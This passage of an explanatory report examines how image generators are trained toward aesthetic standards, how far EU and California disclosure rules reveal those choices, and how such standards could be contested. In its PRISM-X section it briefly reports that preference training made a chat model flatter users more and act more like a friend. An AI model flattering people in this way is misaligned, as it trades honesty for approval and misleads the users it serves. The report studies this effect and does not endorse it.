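Microsoft's summary has the most detail about taste. Its developers paid special attention to images with complex lighting, such as shadows, and to portraits and full-body shots. This appears under "Rationale or purpose of data selection", a heading that isn't in the Commission's template. Several of Microsoft's other additions match topics in AB 2013, so the company may have written one document for both laws. The summary still doesn't explain what the aesthetic filter selected for. The research paper on Mage-Flow, another Microsoft image model, gives the minimum aesthetic score for several stages of training.

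Midjourney had to list the most relevant web domains it had crawled, and it listed ".com, .org, and .net as well as other global sites". Its California disclosure, *AB2013 Documentation* (2026), adds that the company trains on people's ratings and that its models are meant to create "beautiful images and videos". AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, including Midjourney's first public version, but the disclosure names no datasets, so it doesn't show whether Midjourney used LAION's aesthetic subset.

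OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions "human trainers" once, and describes processing only as the use of "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. It says that professionals created data representing "real-world knowledge work", but not how many there were or what guidelines they followed. OpenAI disclosed much more about InstructGPT's contractors in 2022.

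Blankvoort and colleagues developed 242 checks for grading the European summaries. In January 2026 they found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. None of the four came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab website where they publish grades, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. Small and open projects earned most of the top grades. Microsoft's summary received C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, OpenAI's C+ and D+, and Midjourney's D and D+.

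These grades measure how well a company filled in the Commission's form, so a top grade doesn't mean readers can judge its exemplar sets. Bria AI, which trains its image generator on licensed pictures, received an A for usefulness in the January assessment. But Blankvoort and colleagues note that the form requires relatively little about licensed data, and Bria's summary could meet those requirements without explaining how anyone chose the pictures.

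### Trade secrets

In its lawsuit, xAI described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

Supporters of the law have several replies. The advocacy group CAIDP's page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control information the public needs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to a list of ingredients and points out that developers don't have to reveal datasets, algorithms or source code.

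These replies work better for sources than for exemplars. A company didn't create the web pages it collected, but it did create its rules for selecting the best ones. Those rules are more like a recipe than an ingredient, and a rival could copy them. The brief defends AB 2013 partly by stressing how little it requires, an argument that would not justify a law that made companies publish their full selection criteria.

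Still, some developers publish their criteria voluntarily, as Meta did for Emu and Hugging Face did for FineWeb-Edu. These examples show that disclosure is possible, though not that it is harmless, since companies can choose to publish only what they don't mind rivals seeing. Some of the six facts would help a rival very little. If a developer disclosed, for example, that 30 annotators from four countries agreed on 70 percent of pairs, readers would learn a lot about the score without learning how to reproduce it.

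### Cost, privacy and legal risk

Fuller disclosure can be difficult. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects to a proposed California law that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works in their training data. It argues that this information often doesn't exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it.

That is a serious objection to listing every work in a set of billions, but it applies much less to the six facts, because they concern decisions that the developer or its suppliers made, often about a few thousand items. Recording a threshold when someone chooses it takes almost no effort, while reconstructing it years later can be hard, as Taylor and colleagues found with the LAION predictor.

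Annotators' privacy is a stronger reason for caution. Eighteen people rated LAION-Logos. A table dividing them by four age groups, two genders and five regions would have 40 cells, so some people would probably be alone in theirs, and a colleague might recognize them. European data protection law also restricts the collection of information about ethnicity. A developer can reduce the risk by using a voluntary survey, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and reporting each characteristic separately. It may still need to merge small groups into broader categories. A developer can still publish its instructions and rates of agreement, which needn't identify anyone.

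Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that the European summaries mentioned none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. This is consistent with a fear of litigation but doesn't prove it. One stated purpose of the summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so some legal exposure is intended.

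For exemplar sets, the copyright risk of disclosure comes mainly from naming the works or their sources. Publishing the selection criteria and thresholds doesn't reveal whose photographs a company used, but it could create other risks. For example, a guideline to prefer certain faces might become evidence in a discrimination case. A duty to publish written criteria could therefore encourage companies to write less down, unless they also had to keep records of how they made their selections.

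### Partial disclosure

One compromise is to publish the annotation guidelines without revealing the images or the annotators. This can help outsiders explain a model's behavior, as the guide for HPSv3 does. But guidelines show only what annotators were supposed to do. Readers would also need agreement rates between annotators to know whether the guidelines were applied consistently.

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to keep confidential technical documentation that the AI Office can request. This must cover how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, so the office can learn much more about curation than the public can. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules don't specifically require a measure of disagreement between raters, so the office might have to request one.

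The Commission also recommends that companies tell copyright holders, on request, whether training included content from a particular website that isn't in the summary. This is voluntary, and it covers where the content came from, not how it was chosen. A similar arrangement for exemplar sets could let photographers find out whether a company had used their work as an example of good photography.

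Companies could also let approved auditors test a scoring program without releasing it. An auditor could submit the museum images that Taylor and colleagues used and see which passed the company's threshold. This would reveal a preference for one kind of picture even if the written criteria didn't include it. But the auditor would still need the company's records to find out who the raters were, how much they disagreed and how heavily the chosen images counted in training.

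## Ways to contest or replace a chosen standard

People who object to a set of examples can press its developer to describe it more accurately, let users control its influence, offer models with other tastes, or gather examples from a wider group. Researchers and companies have tried versions of each, though the developer has nearly always kept the final say.

### Descriptions in place of a beauty score

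In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture without ranking it. They think any single number for beauty will be deeply flawed, so they don't want a better universal predictor of it. LAION's predictor, for example, would become a measure of photorealism. A developer who kept only high-scoring pictures would then be openly choosing realistic ones, and critics could ask the developer to explain that choice.

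Murray and colleagues grouped the photography contests in AVA, which the predictor was trained on, to identify 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. With such labels, a developer can decide how many blurred pictures to include instead of discarding them for a low quality score. Taylor and colleagues also mention Hunyuan-DiT, an image generator that Tencent designed to be good at Chinese visual elements. Users can check that claim by requesting Chinese subjects, but a claim of "high aesthetic quality" is harder to check.

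A descriptive name can still be inexact, as "photorealism" is for LAION's predictor. Developers can also recombine descriptive measures into a single ranking:

score(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + …

VisionReward, a scorer for generated images, combines ratings of lighting, color, detail and other traits, using a weight to set how much each trait counts. Guo and colleagues complain in *Position* that it puts too much emphasis on brightness, positivity and prominent subjects. Still, critics can dispute a published weight for brightness more easily than a preference encoded in 768 unlabeled numbers.

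Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt the idea. A company that wants to call its generator the best has little reason to admit that different generators suit different purposes. There also seems to be no published test of whether developers choose different pictures when they work from descriptive labels.

### A control for the strength of a preference

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to let users control how strongly a general preference applies. An earlier version of the paper, *Position*, also says users should be able to switch the preference off entirely.

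Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, show one way to do this. At each step of removing noise from a picture, their method calculates the change that the original generator would make and the change that the preference-trained version would make, then combines them:

change = (1 − w) × original + w × trained.

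The user sets w. A value of 0 gives the original generator, 1 gives the trained one, and anything above 1 exaggerates the effect of the training. If the training reached its optimum, setting w is equivalent to replacing β, the penalty for moving away from the original, with β/w.

The earlier example of two equally likely styles shows how much this can matter. The reward for style A is higher by 1, and the developer has trained the generator with β = 0.25:

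| w | Equivalent β | A to B | Share in style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No preference training | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 55 to 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.125 | about 3,000 to 1 | 0.03% |

Jin and colleagues checked the theory on a simple one-dimensional distribution, and the samples closely matched its predictions. Their example pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium mostly show the opposite of what Guo and colleagues want, becoming more detailed and earning higher PickScores as w rises.

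*DeRaDiff* (2026) moves in the other direction. It trained SDXL once with a penalty of 2,000, then adjusted the sampling so that the pictures closely resembled those of a version trained with a penalty of 5,000, which stays nearer to the original. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) also lets the user choose the mix of several rewards.

Turning the control to zero undoes only the last stage of training, so it doesn't produce a neutral generator. The original may have learned from pictures that passed an aesthetic filter. According to *Position*, Flux Dev, the starting point for DanceFlux, had probably gone through some aesthetic training. A method that combines two generators also needs access to both, so users of a closed product depend on the company to offer the control.

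Most people may never touch the control. If 95 percent of users in the example leave w at 1 and the rest set it to 0, style A's share of all pictures falls only from 98 to 96 percent. A control would help people who know about it, but the default would have to change to affect what everyone else sees.

### FLUX.1 Krea's declared taste

The image-tool company Krea tried this with FLUX.1 Krea, which it released in July 2025 with Black Forest Labs, the developer of the Flux generators. Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright light and blurred backgrounds. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a post in which Krea's team reported that LAION's predictor favored bright images and images with women, blurry backgrounds or soft textures. The team considered such scorers useful for removing bad pictures but not for finding good ones.

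Krea's team also made a second criticism, that averaging people's preferences doesn't capture taste. Their post imagines one user who loves high fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. Averaging the two users' preferences would please neither, much as averaging AVA's votes put pictures that divided people at a disadvantage. The team distinguished taste from goals with a correct answer, such as anatomy or legible text, where they thought large and varied data helped.

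Krea trained its model toward one artistic direction. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's post, reports that fewer than 1 million carefully selected samples were enough. Krea also started from a raw version of Flux that had not gone through preference training, so there was less of an earlier taste to undo.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that people liked the model about as much as the company's own closed generator, FLUX1.1 [pro], but gives no figures. Independent tests by Guo and colleagues are more informative. Of the Flux versions they tested, FLUX.1 Krea responded best to requests for unconventional pictures. They also gave it and DanceFlux the same prompts for images criticizing war, pollution, censorship and inequality. They report that FLUX.1 Krea kept the criticism while DanceFlux turned it into something polished,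 and that HPSv3 nonetheless scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs.

This is weaker support for declared taste than it seems. Guo and colleagues suggest that a narrow taste may have left FLUX.1 Krea's other styles intact, but also that the model may have done well because it started from a raw model and was trained lightly. A company could do both without adopting any particular taste. A better test would be to train two copies of the same raw generator equally hard, one on a single team's choices and the other on averaged choices.

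How much Krea declared is also debatable. Black Forest Labs calls the generator "opinionated" and describes its aims as realism, diversity and freedom from oversaturated textures. The announcement gives users a rough idea of what to expect but doesn't identify who chose the pictures or what rules they followed.

### Many declared tastes or one undeclared one

A user who knows that a generator favors realistic photographs can use a different one for drawings, but a user told only that a generator produces "quality" images doesn't learn what it favors. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* predicts that studios will build generators for their own styles as training gets cheaper. Several generators with stated tastes would then be better than one with an unstated taste, provided the tastes really differ and people can afford to switch.

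Neither condition is certain. Companies often build on one another's generators and datasets, and they follow the same fashions. If they all try to eliminate waxy skin, users may get much the same natural-looking photograph from each of them. A company can also overrule people as firmly with a declared taste as with an average, since nobody outside Krea voted on its artistic direction.

Krea soon changed its approach. In May, it announced a new generator, Krea 2, and emphasized users' control over style, including the ability to supply reference pictures, mix several styles and set the strength of each (Krea, 2026). Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that conventional aesthetic filters introduce hidden biases, for instance by rejecting deliberate blur. In pre-training, they used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, never to show the model high-scoring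 ones more often.

The later stages of training are more conventional. Krea fine-tuned the generator on a small set of "highly aesthetic images" and collected people's choices entirely in-house. For reinforcement learning, it relied mainly on a general aesthetic reward model, trained with the same Bradley–Terry method as HPSv3's predecessors. Krea therefore still used a general standard of beauty, although it had removed one from an earlier stage.

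Krea 2 also has a program that expands short prompts into detailed ones. The program tended to settle on a single safe style, so Lee and colleagues rewarded it for producing varied pictures. When they reduced this reward too far, the variety quickly disappeared, so protecting it required continuing effort rather than a single correction to the data.

Users kept control only while the product that offered it was available. According to Krea's 2026 release notes, Krea 3 became the default image model before its API supported style references. Krea later removed FLUX.1 Krea from its app. People who have downloaded the model's public weights can keep using it, which is an advantage of open models for anyone who prefers an older model's taste.

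### Preference data from many countries

Another approach is to ask a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with chat models and rated the answers. Samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rating is linked to an anonymous profile, so researchers can study how people disagree instead of averaging their ratings. However, all the participants spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately White and Western.

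Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested what this data does to a model. They took a small Llama model and trained one version on everyone's ratings together. A second version also learned a short code for each person from that person's own ratings. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked with both versions and two others without knowing which was which:

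| Model | Chosen for best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | Weekly price offered, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Llama with a description of the person in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Ratings from a varied group made the model more popular, but tailoring it to each person added only 1.5 points. This may be because people mostly want similar things from a chat model, or because the dataset's roughly 46 ratings per person are too few to learn someone's taste.

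Part of the gain came from longer answers. The trained versions' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. By that estimate, length alone would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The version trained on everyone's ratings beat the original by a factor of 1.31, so its advantage may have little to do with different cultures' preferences. The personal version still had a significant advantage after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length.

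Training on the ratings also made the model flatter people more and act more like a friend, according to an AI grader. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of these behaviors, but people in the experiment rewarded both, and wider participation can't correct a preference that most participants share.

The PRISM participants could influence a model only by rating the answers they saw. If all the answers are similar, even a diverse group can't express its differences. Researchers at Meta addressed this problem in 2025 with a dataset called Community Alignment. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, and found that people's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. They therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers before collecting almost 200,000 comparisons.

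Developers can't easily save money by simulating people instead of recruiting them. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations, then asked it to rank the models as that person would. It identified the person's favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69 percent of the time. The simulated users ranked the models in nearly the right order overall, but their conversations were much more alike than those of real people. A developer using simulated users could therefore get the average right but miss the minority views the simulation was meant to supply.

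### Disagreement within groups

National averages can hide most of the disagreement. Suppose two countries of equal size differ over whether a chat model should give direct advice, with 60 percent in favor in one and 40 percent in the other. A single worldwide rule satisfies half the people, and separate national rules satisfy only 60 percent. The difference between countries accounts for only 4 percent of the total variance in opinion. Goree and colleagues similarly found that demographics explained very little of the disagreement about photographs.

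Group data is still useful for discovering who is missing. It becomes misleading when a developer treats the average answer from 300 people as the view of a whole country. Training on individual choices avoids this, and researchers are trying it with image generators too. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a generator that learns a new user's taste from a few pairs of pictures. *PIPE* treats each person's taste as a mixture of several basic types:

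reward for person u = λ₁r₁(x) + λ₂r₂(x) + …

Here each r is the taste of one type, and the λ values are that person's weights. Someone who resembles none of the types will still get a poor fit.

*PIPE* reports that its images beat SDXL's 66.2 percent of the time. SDXL had no comparable preference training, so this result doesn't show how much personalization contributed. In PRISM-X, personalization contributed only a small amount.

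### Pictures chosen by the people they show

Some researchers have asked communities to supply the pictures. A team led from Carnegie Mellon University worked with people from China, India, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea to collect small sets of captioned images of their own cultures. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these sets and asked 51 people from the five countries to judge the results. The participants found the new pictures more culturally relevant and less stereotyped than the original generator's. A further method, SCoFT, improved the pictures again by steering the generator away from its earlier misrepresentations.

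This is direct evidence that a small set chosen by different people can change a generator's output. But the project involved only 51 people in five countries, and about ten people per country is too few to show whether, for example, urban and rural Nigerians would agree. The project also changed only the researchers' copy of the generator, so ordinary users of Stable Diffusion saw no difference in their pictures.

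Taylor and colleagues argue that adding images of underrepresented groups to a dataset can harm those groups. Their example is the LAION subset of images with aesthetic scores of 6.5 or more, where 15,706 captions mention women, 102 mention "gay" or "gays", and nine mention "transgender". Adding more images of gay and transgender people could help a generator depict them better, but it would also supply more material for imitation and sexual images. Taylor and colleagues note that thousands of men on the social network X had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and girls. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can tell whether Grok relied on LAION's data, and they call for research on whether aesthetic filtering makes such images more common.

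Leaving a group out of the training data gives its members limited protection, since image editors can alter uploaded photographs of people who were never in it. The generator also still depicts the group using whatever stereotypes it learned elsewhere. Consent matters more than the number of pictures. People in the Carnegie Mellon project helped choose what to contribute, a choice that most artists and women in LAION's subset did not have. The researchers also designed SCoFT to learn general features of the pictures rather than copy them.

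### Whether a challenge has changed anything

Developers can also consult the public without acting on the results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chat model. Anthropic trained one small research model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

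Participants could write rules and vote on them, but Anthropic edited the final list and could decide which rules, if any, to use in a product. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

Challenges over legality have led to bigger changes than challenges over taste. LAION withdrew LAION-5B after child abuse images were found in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 suspect links removed. As of January 2026, it had made no comparable change to the aesthetic predictor. Developers who moved away from the predictor's preferences did so for their own reasons. The HPSv3 team retrained a predictor because it favored oil paintings, and Krea stopped using high scores to choose its pre-training pictures. There is no well-documented case of outsiders persuading a company to replace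 an exemplar set because they disagreed with its taste.

The nearest success is the engineering association IEEE's 2024 decision to ban a single test image from its publications. Researchers at the University of Southern California scanned the photograph, of the *Playboy* model Lena Forsén, in 1973 to test image compression, and it became a standard test image. Critics objected for decades that it made computing less welcoming to women. IEEE could enforce the ban because it decides which papers it publishes, but no outside body has similar power over the pictures a company uses to fine-tune its generator.
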